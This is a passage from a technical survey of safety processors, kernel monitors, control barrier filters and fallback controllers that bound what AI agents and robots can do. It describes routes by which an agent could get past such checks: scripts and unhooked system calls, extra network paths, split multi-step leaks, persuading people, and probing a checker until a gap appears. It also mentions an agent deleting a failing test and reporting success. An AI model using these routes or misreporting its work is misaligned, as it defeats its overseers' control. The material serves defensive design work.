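| Average time per task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |
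| Part of that time spent on local work | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |
| Average time with the ledger switched on | – | 95.0 s | +4% over *Airlock* without it |

The agents spent over 70% of the time waiting for the language model, so a third more local work made little difference overall. The 7% figure is rough because the agents took different numbers of steps in each run. On tasks that mainly used the disk, they finished 4% faster with *Airlock*. Network-style traffic between the two virtual machines was 51% to 70% slower than between two programs in one virtual machine, so an agent that moves large amounts of data would slow down more.

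*Airlock* describes several limits. The host schedules both virtual machines, so it can delay or stop either. It also handles a few of the agent's requests for device information, and a host that cooperated with the agent could receive a message through the values or timing of those requests. The design does not protect against physical attacks or misuse of a service that the policy permits. Both virtual machines run on the same processor. The researchers suggest moving the supervisor's work to a networking chip like the one that runs NVIDIA's Sentry, but they have not built this. They note that such a version would also have to leave no path around the chip.

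### Paths around a check on tool calls

Many agent systems check only tool calls, the structured requests in which a model names a tool and supplies its inputs. This check is easy to add, but it misses indirect actions. Suppose a programming agent must test its code before it commits a change (enters it in the project's permanent record). If the agent asks a tool to commit the change, the check can block it. But if the agent runs a script containing the same command, the check receives only a request to run a file. Programmers often put such commands in scripts, so the agent may do this without trying to hide anything.

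Zheng and colleagues moved the check into the operating system's kernel. Their system, ActPlane, examines events such as starting a program, writing a file or opening a connection, whichever program causes them. The researchers took 38 rules from 15 software projects and prepared five recordings of agent behaviour for each rule. Two recordings obeyed the rule, and three broke it, either directly, through a script or through a file that appeared harmless.

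ActPlane detected 77% of the 114 violations. A language model that judged each tool call, a filter that searched for text patterns and a system that tracked data between tool calls each detected between 34% and 40%. All four detected direct violations about equally well, but the three checks on tool calls missed nearly every violation in the harmless-looking files. ActPlane wrongly interfered in 18 of the 76 recordings without violations, compared with 24 to 28 for the others.

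Most of the difference therefore comes from where the check happens, but the wording of the rules also matters. When the researchers showed a language model the violations that ActPlane had missed and let it revise the rules once, detection rose to 95%. This figure is generous because the retest used the same violations.

The extra work slowed a replay of an agent's actions by 1.9% with 32 rules loaded. Building the Linux kernel, which starts programs and opens files almost constantly, took 6.5% longer with 32 rules and up to 8.4% longer with 100. No rule fired during these measurements, so they don't include the time it takes to handle a violation.

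Even ActPlane does not achieve complete mediation. It checks every event that reaches one of its hooks, the places in the kernel where its code runs, but some effects never reach a hook. In a further test with 361 office and personal-assistant tasks, agents without ActPlane behaved unsafely in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of these. Some of the 28 it missed were harmful messages or harmful text in files, which it is not designed to assess. The rest took place inside another service, for instance when an agent changed a database. ActPlane had a suitable rule for these, but the agent reached the same result along a path without a hook.

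*Governed MCP* also enforces its rules in the kernel, and its developer tried to count every path from an agent to the rest of the system. Agents run in a sandbox and can call a fixed set of functions outside it or use registered tools. Ordinary programs outside the sandbox use system calls, which are direct requests to the kernel.

| Kind of path | Total | Checked | No check needed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
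| Functions available to sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Registered tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| All paths | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The ten paths that need no check either only read descriptive information or touch nothing that the rules protect. The six open paths are the system calls *put*, *fetch*, *kv_set*, *kv_get*, *send_msg* and *recv_msg*, whose names suggest that programs use them to store and retrieve data and to exchange messages. The developer plans to add checks to all six. Sandboxed agents cannot make system calls themselves, so an agent would presumably need a flaw in the sandbox, or help from a program outside it, to use them.

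An earlier version of the paper claimed that all 123 paths were mediated. To his credit, the developer withdrew that claim after rebuilding the count, but the withdrawal shows how easily such a claim can be wrong. The new count can include only the paths he knew to list, and it depends on the sandbox and the kernel having no exploitable flaws.

ActPlane and Governed MCP run in the operating system rather than on separate hardware, so an agent that takes over the kernel can switch them off. A separate chip on the network cable would keep working, but it could check only what leaves through that cable. The agent could bypass it through a wireless adapter, or through a second computer that accepts files from the agent and has its own internet connection. With separate hardware, complete mediation therefore depends partly on someone physically inspecting the building for other connections.

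### From the robot's model to its motors

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other machines that use AI, describes the layers between a robot's decisions and its movements. In the warehouse robot, the main model chooses a speed, and planning and control software turns it into a command. Middleware, such as the widely used Robot Operating System, delivers the command to a driver, the program that operates a particular device. The driver sends the command over a bus, a set of wires that several devices share, to the motor controller, a small computer next to the motor. The controller converts the command into pulses of electrical power that turn the wheels.

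A designer can put a gate at several points along this path.

| Position of the gate | What it can check | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Between the model and the control software | The whole planned movement | Errors in the control software, or another program that sends its own commands |
| In the middleware | The requested speed and perhaps which program sent it | A program that uses the driver directly |
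| On the bus, before the motor controller | The speed command itself | A faulty or compromised motor controller |
| Between the motor controller and the motor | Whether the motor should have power at all | Momentum, a slope or a broken brake |

Only the last two positions suit a safety processor on separate hardware, unless the designer also moves the control software off the main computer. On CAN, a common type of bus, every device receives every message, so a safety processor that is merely connected to the same wires sees messages without blocking them. To let it block messages, an engineer has to cut the bus in two, with the main computer on one side and the motor controller on the other, and have the safety processor pass messages between them.

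A gate in this position still can't protect against a faulty or compromised motor controller. Feng and colleagues warn that compromised control software can change a robot's physical behaviour. Suppose the safety processor approves a speed of half a metre per second, but the motor controller, because of a fault or altered firmware, drives the wheels at two. The robot breaks its speed limit even though every command that reached the gate obeyed it, so checking the commands more strictly would not help.

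The remedy is to put a second control after the motor controller. A sensor on the wheel, with its own wire to the safety processor, can measure the real speed, and a switch can cut the motor's power if the speed is too high. The switch can't choose a safer speed, and the robot may keep rolling after the power is cut, so it also needs a brake. The designer should also prevent the main computer from installing new firmware on the motor controller over the bus. Otherwise the model might be able to change the part that the gate relies on.

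### Harm through permitted actions

Even with complete mediation, a model can do harm through a series of permitted actions that are each harmless on their own. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, describe an agent that is allowed to read a sensitive file and to send data over the network. Together, these permissions let it leak the file. With fixed permissions, the operator has to remove one of them to prevent this. *ClawLess* instead allows rules that depend on what has already happened, so the agent loses its outgoing connections only after it has read the file.

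A rule that blocks outgoing traffic after an agent reads a sensitive file works only if someone has marked the file as sensitive, and it also blocks harmless traffic. The safety processor has to record earlier actions and recognise a dangerous combination before the agent completes it. An agent could spread the steps over several weeks, or several agents could take one step each. A safety processor that receives only one agent's requests could not detect a combination split between agents.

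Persuasion is harder still to check. If the software agent may send e-mail, it can ask a person to do what its own rules forbid, and that person's actions do not pass through the safety processor. The request may be a polite message to an approved address. An operator can limit whom the agent may write to, but an assistant that can't write to anyone is much less useful.

Mickens and colleagues plan for a model that persuades a technician to alter Guillotine's hardware. They call for cases that reveal tampering and for regular inspections that also check for added equipment. An inspection can find an extra network cable, but perhaps only after the model has used it for a month.

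When Guillotine opens a network connection, it also identifies itself with a certificate, so that the receiving computer can treat the traffic with suspicion. This helps only if the receiving computer acts on the certificate, and someone reading an e-mail from the agent would probably never see it. Guillotine also refuses connections from other Guillotine systems, to prevent models from working together to improve themselves.

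## Turning a limit on behaviour into a rule the processor can check

A safety processor needs a rule to check each action against. People usually state limits in ordinary language, such as "keep a safe distance" or "don't leak customer data", so someone has to turn these words into a calculation with a definite answer. If the calculation leaves out part of the meaning, the processor won't enforce that part.

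### Five kinds of rule

The more a rule can express, the harder it usually is to verify.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the processor needs | How far a team can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | No faster than 1 m/s | A number from the request | For every possible input |
| Allow-list | Connect only to these 40 addresses | The request and the list | Completely, though people must judge whether each entry belongs there |
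| State machine | No outgoing connections after reading a sensitive file | The request and a record of earlier events | Completely, if there are few states |
| Safety filter | Drive more slowly the closer the obstacle is | The request, sensor readings and a model of how the robot moves | The calculation completely, the sensors and the model only by measurement |
| Learned classifier | Refuse anything that looks dangerous | Text, images or other rich data | Only on examples |

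A speed stored in 16 bits has 65,536 possible values, and a test program can try them all in a moment. A rule that uses two such numbers has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and testing them all would take 72 minutes at a million tests per second. The number of possible black-and-white pictures of only 100 by 100 pixels has more than 3,000 digits, so nobody can test a classifier on all of them.

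The processor can check an allow-list as easily as a numerical limit. An allow-list also blocks anything its writers didn't foresee, whereas a list of forbidden addresses lets every unforeseen address through.

A state machine adds memory. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, and certain events move it from one to another. The *ClawLess* rule about sensitive files needs only two states, "before" and "after" the agent has read one. It is better to record only what the rule needs, because recording separately which of 40 sensitive files the agent has read would take about 1.1 trillion states, one for each possible combination.

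A learned classifier is a neural network that assigns labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". Meta trained Llama Guard, for example, to label text this way, and like every such network it gets some cases wrong.

A small chip can enforce "Keep below this speed" because the request already contains the speed, which is the only quantity the rule mentions. "Do not deceive" is harder to check because it mentions no such quantity. The processor would need to establish what is true, what the reader will conclude from the message, and probably also what the main model was trying to achieve. For example, if the software agent deletes a failing test and then reports that all tests have passed, the report is literally true, so a chip that compared it with the test results would detect no problem.

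A designer can still enforce a small part of such a limit by choosing a fact that the processor can record itself. For instance, the processor could count the tests before and after the agent's work and attach both numbers to the report. This would expose the deleted test, but not a test that the agent had rewritten to always pass.

### A safety filter for the robot

A safety filter changes a requested action as little as possible to keep the system within a safe set, the situations that the designer accepts. The warehouse robot is in the safe set as long as x, its distance to the nearest obstacle, is at least the minimum distance d.

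*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) explains that engineers often describe the safe set with a function h that is zero or positive inside it. Here, h is x − d, the margin the robot has left. This function is a control barrier function if the robot always has a command that keeps the margin from shrinking too fast.

1. The robot drives straight at the obstacle with speed v, so the margin shrinks by v metres per second.
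2. The designer lets the margin shrink only in proportion to its size, at a rate of at most a × h, where a is a constant.
3. Together these give v ≤ a(x − d).
4. Among the permitted speeds, the filter picks the one closest to the request. If the request is u, the filter minimises (v − u)², which here simply means taking the smaller of u and a(x − d).

With several motors, the last step becomes a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program, which the processor must solve again whenever the situation changes.

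Take a = 2 per second, d = 0.5 m and x = 1.0 m. The permitted speed is

2 × (1.0 − 0.5) = 1.0 m/s.

If the main model outputs a speed of 1.6 m/s, the filter reduces it to 1.0 m/s. A speed of 0.8 m/s passes unchanged. At a distance of 0.6 m the limit is 0.2 m/s, and at 0.5 m it is zero.

If the robot always drives as fast as the filter allows, the margin after t seconds is its original size times e^(−at). With a = 2, the half-metre margin shrinks to about 7 cm after one second and 1 cm after two, but never reaches zero. A real processor checks at intervals, and the robot keeps its speed in between. For this value of a, the margin stays positive if the processor checks more often than every half second. If the checks are further apart, the robot can get closer than the minimum distance before the next one.

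The derivation also assumes that the robot reaches a commanded speed at once. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to such filters, gives the general condition that the command must directly affect how fast the constrained quantity changes. A speed command meets this condition, but a motor force command does not, because force affects the distance only by changing the speed. For force commands, the filter needs a more complex barrier function that accounts for the current speed and therefore the stopping distance. According to *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024), the main difficulties in practice are finding a valid barrier function and respecting the limits of the motors and brakes.

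### A wrong distance reading

Now suppose that the obstacle is still 1.0 m away, but the sensor reads 1.4 m. The filter calculates

2 × (1.4 − 0.5) = 1.8 m/s

and lets the request for 1.6 m/s through, although it is 60% above the real limit. The processor worked perfectly. It ran the right program, applied the right rule and made no arithmetic mistake, so neither better isolation nor a proof of the code would have helped.

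If the sensor always reads 0.4 m too much, the robot will approach to within 0.1 m of obstacles instead of 0.5 m. An error of more than half a metre would let it drive into them. Wheels that turn 10% faster than commanded are a less serious problem. They have the same effect as raising a from 2 to 2.2, so the robot approaches faster but still stays at least 0.5 m away. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) analyses errors of this second kind, where a system moves somewhat differently from its model.

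The designer can allow for a bad sensor by subtracting the largest plausible error from each reading. If that error is 0.4 m, a reading of 1.4 m gives a limit of 1.0 m/s, which is correct in the example. But when the sensor is accurate and reads 1.0 m, the limit falls to 0.2 m/s and the robot moves very slowly. Adding another type of sensor and using the shorter of the two readings slows the robot less, as long as the same dust or glare doesn't affect both.

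### What a filter does to the task

A filter can keep the robot safe and still prevent it from doing its job. Suppose the robot has to reach a shelf behind a pillar, and the main model keeps requesting full speed straight ahead. The filter slows the robot almost to a standstill half a metre from the pillar, and the robot stays there. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that a filter can create such resting points even if the original controller would have reached the goal from any starting point. Some of these resting points are stable, so the system returns to them after a small push.

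Filters can also make a system unstable. Near the limit, control may switch back and forth between the original controller and the filter. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (Lawan, Carrasco and Su, 2026) explains how this switching can destabilise a system that would be stable under either one alone. The paper gives designers a test for linear systems with a single constraint, but the test needs the equations of the original controller, which a large neural network doesn't provide in any usable form. After a change of model, a robot can therefore still keep its minimum distance but may no longer move smoothly.

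Sometimes no safe action exists. If a person runs at the robot at three metres per second, and the robot can reverse at only two, no command will preserve the minimum distance. The formula then has no solution, and the designer has to decide what the robot should do instead.

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a filter that chooses the action with the least predicted harm in such cases. They tested it on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. After a strong push, the robot gave up its balance and fell away from a person standing nearby. In a walking task, the filter reached a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the robot's unfiltered task score. They also demonstrated the filter on a real humanoid.

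Few engineers could write a formula for falling considerately, so this is an improvement over the simple filter. But neural networks estimate both the danger and the correction, and Zhang and colleagues call the result a "practical safety estimate instead of a formal certificate". For verification, their filter is closer to a learned classifier than to a(x − d).

### Governable AI's proof

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) claim in *Governable AI* that their design is provably safe even against an AI of unlimited intelligence deliberately seeking a catastrophe. Their Rule Enforcement Module sits between the AI and the actuators (the motors, brakes and other parts that act on the world). It lets through each command that obeys the rules and replaces any other with a permitted command, which may be to do nothing.

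The module has an interpreter, which translates rules from near-natural language into a formal version, and an engine that applies them. The rules must be deterministic, without probabilities or recursion (rules that refer back to themselves). This restriction and the limited range of inputs let engineers test every path through the code or prove it correct. One of the paper's example rules for a car reduces any steering angle that exceeds the maximum for the current speed.

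That rule needs two numbers. Another example, "slow down or brake when encountering obstacles", is just as short but much harder to apply, because something first has to recognise the obstacle. If the main model does this, the rule depends on the model it is supposed to limit. If the module does it from camera images, it needs a learned classifier and is no longer small or easy to verify. A distance sensor can detect a wall without a classifier, but it can't distinguish a person from a cardboard box.

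The proof rests on three assumptions about the AI and its surroundings:

- **H1:** The AI and the system it controls run on physically separate devices.
- **H2:** The AI can attack through software and networks, but not by physically altering the hardware.
- **H3:** People can define rules that, if fully enforced, prevent the AI from compromising critical systems in ways that threaten society.

The argument also relies on two standard cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that anyone can check.

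1. Before the module starts, the hardware platform checks its signature. If the signature is valid, the running program is the one its developers signed.
2. The module checks the signature on the rules. If it is valid, these are the rules that the responsible body signed.
3. The genuine module with the genuine rules therefore turns every command into the output that the rules prescribe.
4. By H3, that output is acceptable.

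The cryptography supports only the first two steps, which establish that the signed module is running with the signed rules. Without it, an attacker could replace either of them. The third step also assumes that the module's code does what its specification requires. The fourth applies H3, so whether the outputs are acceptable depends entirely on an assumption about the people who write the rules.

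Suppose someone misplaces a decimal point and signs a minimum distance of 0.05 m for the warehouse robot instead of 0.5 m. The signature is valid, the module is genuine, and the first three steps of the proof are still correct, but the robot drives to within five centimetres of people.

The formal version of H3 states only that a suitable rule exists. The proof then treats this rule as the one the responsible body has signed, but a good rule can exist without anyone having found it. Wang and colleagues explicitly place the completeness of the rules outside the paper's scope, calling it "not a technical issue". They add that the rules need to cover only current and near-future risks, since people can update them. This is sensible for traffic rules but much less convincing against an AI of unlimited intelligence, which would presumably look for a harmful action that nobody had foreseen.

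H3 also requires an acceptable command in every possible state, so it fails in cases like that of the running person. The proof does not distinguish between the real state and the state that the module calculates from its sensors, so a robot that reads 1.4 m when the real value is 1.0 m still satisfies the theorem.

### Governable AI's tests

Wang and colleagues tested the module on a route-planning task in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, had to find a path through grids of passable and impassable squares. They generated ten random maps of each size and ran repeated tests. If the model tried to move onto an impassable square, the module blocked the step, returned an explanation of the violation and let the model try again until it proposed a permitted step.

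| Size of the grid | Success of the model alone | Success with checking and replanning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 | 10% | 100% |

The improvement is large, but the task suits the method unusually well. The module has a perfect map, so it cannot misread the state. A single rule covers everything that can go wrong, so H3 is true by construction. The explanations and retries also help the model plan, so the improvement in the table does not come only from refusing bad steps. The paper reports ordinary planning mistakes here and no attempt by the model to find a gap in the rule.

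The researchers also tried to bypass the module using a separate process that simulated a malicious AI. A small program in the Linux kernel allowed only the module to open the port to the actuators, so it blocked this process. The hardware platform also checks the kernel's signature before the kernel starts, but this check cannot stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw in a genuine kernel while it is running.

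The prototype therefore relies on operating-system software to enforce complete mediation, so its trusted computing base includes all of Linux. The formal proof doesn't remove this reliance, because it covers only the module's outputs, not whether anything else can reach the actuators. The prototype would be harder to bypass if the AI ran on a separate device, as H1 requires, and could reach the motors only through the module.

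### Laboratory rules compiled into checks

The proof assumes that the interpreter translates each rule correctly. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how well such a translation works for robots in a chemistry laboratory. They collected 203 safety rules from laboratory manuals, chemical hazard statements and experts. Paraphrases brought the total to 812 examples, and five annotators reviewed the structured version of each. The researchers then trained a language model to convert a sentence into this structured form.

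For hydrochloric acid, the rule "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations" becomes a form with these entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kind of rule | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions that trigger the check | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The destination container must not already hold an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
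| Response | Block the action |

A compiler uses the form to select a ready-made check from a library and fill in the details. Only this ordinary code runs while the robot works. The language model does its translation beforehand, so an engineer can read and test each check before the robot picks up a bottle. This is probably the best use of a language model in such a design, because the engineer has a chance to find mistakes in the translation.

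The researchers tested the checks on 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of them unsafe.

| Source of the structured rules | Unsafe scenarios caught, of 70 | False alarms, of 30 safe scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 34 | 9 |
| Trained language model | 41 | 7 |
| Human annotators | 54 | 4 |

Imperfect translation accounts for the difference between 41 and 54. The other 16 unsafe scenarios got past every version because the library had no suitable check for them. For instance, it could not track a reaction that gives off heat. Even a perfect translator would therefore have missed 23% of the unsafe scenarios.

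The language model did worse on rules from a kind of source it had not been trained on, reproducing the condition exactly in only 23% of cases. It was much better at identifying which actions a rule applies to. Yang and colleagues argue that this matters most, because the ready-made check supplies much of the rest once it runs at the right moment.

The paper also reports that the rate of unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8% when the language model that translated the checks was trained. Both figures come from runs with checks, so the drop measures the benefit of training the translator, not the benefit of having checks. In most of the simulated runs, the safety software itself counted the violations, so the count omits any it failed to recognise.

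The compiler rejects any form it cannot turn into a check. This keeps faulty code out of the robot, but the robot then lacks that rule unless someone notices the rejection and writes the check by hand. All the tests took place in simulation, where the software has a record of what every container holds. In a real laboratory, a wrong label on a bottle would have the same effect as the wrong distance reading.

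### A language model as the checker

Some limits are hard to turn into rules a processor can check. To apply "don't carry an open drink over electronics", a checker has to recognise the drink, the electronics and the path between them. In *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a large commercial model plans a robot arm's movements, and a second model makes such judgements. The second model examines the camera images before the task begins, before each action, and before the gripper opens or the robot pours something. It gives each proposal a safety score between 0 and 1, and the software allows the proposal only if the score is above a threshold. Both models receive the same 13 written safety rules.

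The researchers first tried GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model, as the checker. Each check took about 20 seconds, and a task needed ten or more, so checking would have added over three minutes per task. (The paper's supplement lists about 12 seconds per check.) The researchers then switched to decision models, which return a score or a choice instead of written text and take 1.5 to 2 seconds.

The arm can wait that long, and the checks added less than 2% to the average run because the planning model was so slow. The warehouse robot can't wait, because at two metres per second it travels 40 metres in 20 seconds and at least three metres during even the faster check. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of robots that run on such models, warn that such a delay can make a correct decision useless when milliseconds count.

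Zhu and colleagues counted how often each planning model caused harm or came close to it, for example by carrying a knife over someone's hand. They ran 92 tasks three times each in simulation and 13 tasks once each on the physical robot.

| Planning model | Harm in simulation, without and with LEASH | Harm on the physical robot, without and with LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 15.4% → 0% |
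| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 38.5% → 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 15.4% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 23.1% → 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | – | 76.9% → 38.5% |

The physical results are less certain than they look, because a robot that causes harm in one run out of five on average could still complete 13 runs without causing any. The simulation gives stronger evidence that the whole system works, at least with capable planning models.

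But much of the improvement comes from the planning models' own refusals rather than from the checker. The default decision model blocked only about half of the unsafe tasks in simulation. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest, since their instructions included the same safety rules. The most harm remained with GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7, which often failed to follow instructions. With GPT-6 Luna as the planner, between 25 and 33 unsafe actions passed the check on individual actions, depending on which decision model did the checking. LEASH is therefore a weak barrier against a model that ignores the rules, though it is a good aid for a cooperative one.

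A designer can combine a learned check with a simple one. A model can reject a command to put a phone in a bowl of water, which no numerical limit would catch, while a small chip behind it enforces the robot arm's maximum speed even if the model has approved a faster movement. Only the speed limit is then guaranteed, and the operator should say so when describing the product.

### A hundred attempts

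A checker that catches 99% of bad actions sounds reliable, but a model can try more than once. If it makes 100 attempts and each has an independent 1% chance of success, the checker stops all of them with a probability of

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

At least one bad action therefore gets through with a probability of 63%. The risk for other numbers follows in the same way.

| Share of bad actions missed | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
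|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

An agent that makes thousands of requests a day could reach the right-hand column within a morning if enough of them were bad. A badly planned task could lead it to request the same kind of forbidden action repeatedly in slightly different forms.

Real misses are not independent, so the risk can be lower or higher than in the table. Suppose there are 100 kinds of bad action, and a fixed rule always misses one of them and always catches the other 99. A model that picks one kind at random and repeats it has a 1% chance of success, however often it tries. A model that tries each kind once is certain to find the gap, after about 50 attempts on average, and can then use it every time. The miss rate starts at 1% in all these cases, so an operator who knows only that figure knows very little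 about the risk from a persistent model.

LabGuard's results show how much misses can overlap. The three versions of the checks missed 36, 29 and 16 of the 70 unsafe scenarios. If these misses had been independent, the three versions would have had about three in common. They had 16 in common because they all used the same library, so running all three side by side would have caught nothing that the best one missed.

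In LEASH, the checker and the planning model work from the same camera images, so a problem with the images can also cause both to fail. The default checker's decisions about whole tasks were right in 67% to 73% of cases on the physical robot, compared with 81% in simulation for the same planning models. Zhu and colleagues think the poorer images from the real cameras are the likely reason.

Feedback also affects the risk. In the grid test, the module explained every refusal, which helped the model correct honest mistakes. If the rule had a gap, the same explanations would help a model find it. LEASH tells the planning model only that the checker has refused an action, not the score, so the model cannot tell how close the action came to being allowed. The model's instructions also forbid it to resubmit a refused action unchanged, though this depends on the model following them.

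The safety processor can limit attempts itself by counting refusals and accepting no more requests after the third. If each check independently had a 1% chance of missing a violation, this would hold the risk of one getting through to about 3% per task. The count has to survive a restart, or the model could begin the task again with three new attempts. The limit also stops models that are merely bad at the task. GPT-4o-mini navigated only 10% of the largest grids without help, so it would probably have used up its three refusals on many of them.

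## What the processor does when a rule is broken

When a safety processor refuses a request, the robot or agent is usually partway through a task. The warehouse robot may be rolling towards a shelf, and the software agent may have deleted an old file but not yet saved the new one. If the processor's response is badly chosen, it can do more harm than the violation would have.

| Response, from mild to severe | What must still work | Harm it can do |
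|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | The gate, and a safe default while no valid command arrives | A job stays half finished |
| Substitute a safe action | Also the sensors or records needed to choose the substitute | The main model may plan as if its own action had gone ahead |
| Hand over to a fallback controller | Also that controller, its power supply and the motors | A sudden change of control, usually with worse performance |
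| Slow the model | The circuit that slows it, and something to trigger the circuit | Late commands, and delays for other users of the chip |
| Cut its connections | A switch on every path the model can use | People lose remote access, and other systems lose a service |
| Remove power | A switch, and brakes that work without electricity | Lost evidence and unsaved work, falling loads, no further control |

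The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House, covers the severe end of this range. It would require developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system, according to the Center for AI Safety.

Refusing an agent's request for a connection is easy, because an unopened connection does nothing. It's less clear what refusal means on the robot, because if the safety processor discards a request for a new speed, the motor controller may keep the wheels turning at the old one. The designer therefore has to decide what the motors do when no valid command arrives.

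A task with several steps is harder to refuse safely. Suppose the agent moves a customer database by copying it, deleting the original and then registering the new address. If the safety processor refuses only the last step, the data still exists but no program can find it.

Replacing a blocked action with a permitted one can avoid some of these problems. The safety filter substitutes a lower speed, and an agent's safety processor could save an e-mail as a draft instead of sending it. The processor should report the change to the model, because otherwise the agent may wait for a reply to an e-mail that was never sent.

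For a warehouse robot, the obvious substitute for a forbidden action is to stop. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than before. Pulling over would be better, but it requires working steering and a way to find a free stretch of road. Finding one probably requires cameras and a neural network, which then become part of the trusted computing base. Stopping appeals to designers in large part because it needs very little equipment.

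### The Simplex architecture

A fallback controller helps only if it takes over while the machine can still recover. The Simplex architecture is a way of deciding when to hand over control. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Lui Sha and colleagues proposed it in 1994 for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems.

It has three parts:

- **The advanced controller** does the job well but comes with no guarantee of safety. In an AI system, this is the main model.
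- **The fallback controller** does the job less well, or merely brings the machine to a halt, but is simple enough for engineers to analyse.
- **The safety monitor** decides which of the two controls the machine.

The monitor checks whether the fallback controller could still recover from the machine's current state, such as its position and speed. The engineers work out the set of recoverable states in advance. While the machine is inside this set, the main model may control it, and the monitor doesn't have to judge whether the model's commands make sense. When the machine reaches the edge of the set, the monitor switches to the fallback controller. It returns control to the main model only when the machine is well inside the set again, since otherwise the two controllers might alternate many times a second.

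To work out the set, engineers need to know how the machine moves and what the fallback controller does. They don't need equations for the main model, which is a great advantage when that model is a neural network.

Strictly speaking, the monitor should test the state that the next command will produce, rather than the current state. Otherwise, a single extreme command could take the machine from just inside the set to a state it cannot recover from.

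The meaning of "recoverable" is less obvious for the software agent. It could cover whatever a backup can undo. The fallback controller could then be a short program that closes the agent's connections and restores the files from an hour-old backup. This works for deleted files but not for a password that has already been leaked.

### The time budget

For the warehouse robot, the fallback controller can simply brake. A state is then recoverable if the robot has room to stop before it reaches the minimum distance from the obstacle. The room it needs depends on its speed v, its braking b and the delay t before the brakes take effect:

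stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2b).

Suppose that the robot drives at 1.6 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². With a delay of 0.1 seconds, it needs

1.6 × 0.1 + 1.6² / 8 = 0.16 + 0.32 = 0.48 m.

With a delay of 0.5 seconds, it needs

1.6 × 0.5 + 0.32 = 1.12 m.

The brakes are equally good in both cases, so the extra 64 cm is the distance the robot covers at full speed before it starts to slow down.

The safety filter described earlier allows 1.6 m/s once the obstacle is at least 1.3 m away. If the robot has to make a full stop at that speed and distance, it stops 0.82 m from the obstacle with the short delay and 0.18 m from it with the long one, which breaks the half-metre limit.

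The formula also gives the longest delay the designer can accept. Between 1.3 m and the half-metre limit, the robot has 0.8 m. Braking takes 0.32 m of that, and the robot covers the other 0.48 m in 0.3 seconds. The brakes must take effect within this time. A sensor that measures ten times a second can use up 0.1 seconds before the obstacle appears in the data. If the brakes need another 0.1 seconds to grip, only 0.1 seconds remain for the calculation and all the messages. If the main computer has frozen, the safety processor must also wait for part of this time before it can treat a command as missing rather than late.

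On a wet floor, the robot might brake at only 2 m/s². The braking distance doubles to 0.64 m, and the whole time budget shrinks to 0.1 seconds, which the sensor alone can use up. The designer has to calculate with the worst floor and the longest delay, because a robot that stops in time on average can still hit someone.

For the agent, the effect of a delay is measured in data rather than distance. On a connection that carries 10 megabytes per second, a half-second delay lets 5 megabytes out.

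### Neural networks with a fallback controller

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (preprint September 2025, journal publication 2026) applies Simplex to two machines controlled by neural networks. In both, a hypervisor called CLARE divides a single AMD chip into two domains. The neural network runs under Linux in one domain, which the researchers treat as untrustworthy. The monitor and the fallback controller run in the other, and only that domain can operate the motors.

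The first machine is a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. The controller has to keep the rod balanced upright by moving the arm. The state x consists of four numbers, the two angles and the speeds at which they change. Every two milliseconds, the monitor combines them into an instability index,

xᵀPx,

where P is a table of constants that the researchers calculated beforehand. The index is 0 when the rod is upright and at rest, and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. At 1, the monitor switches to the fallback controller. It returns control to the neural network when the index falls below 0.1.

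Nobody can calculate the recoverable set of such a system exactly, so the researchers used a shape that should fit inside it. In simulation, they sampled states on the edge of this shape and varied the pendulum's physical constants by 5%. The fallback controller recovered from every state they sampled, but they acknowledge that sampling can't rule out failure from other states.

In the test on the real pendulum, someone gave the rod a strong push. The neural network made the situation worse, so the monitor switched to the fallback controller, which steadied the rod before the network took over again. The paper shows one recorded episode and gives no success rate, so it demonstrates this recovery without measuring how reliable it is.

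Calculating the index never took more than 0.4 microseconds. The neural network's commands took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds to arrive. The limit was 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 commands met it by only 24 microseconds. The system doesn't depend on this narrow margin, because the monitor also checks whether a fresh command has arrived and can treat a late one as a fault.

The researchers left out the prediction of the next state because they had little computing time to spare, considered their estimate of the recoverable set very cautious, and never saw a single command carry the pendulum out of that set. They advise other designers to account for the possibility that one command could do so.
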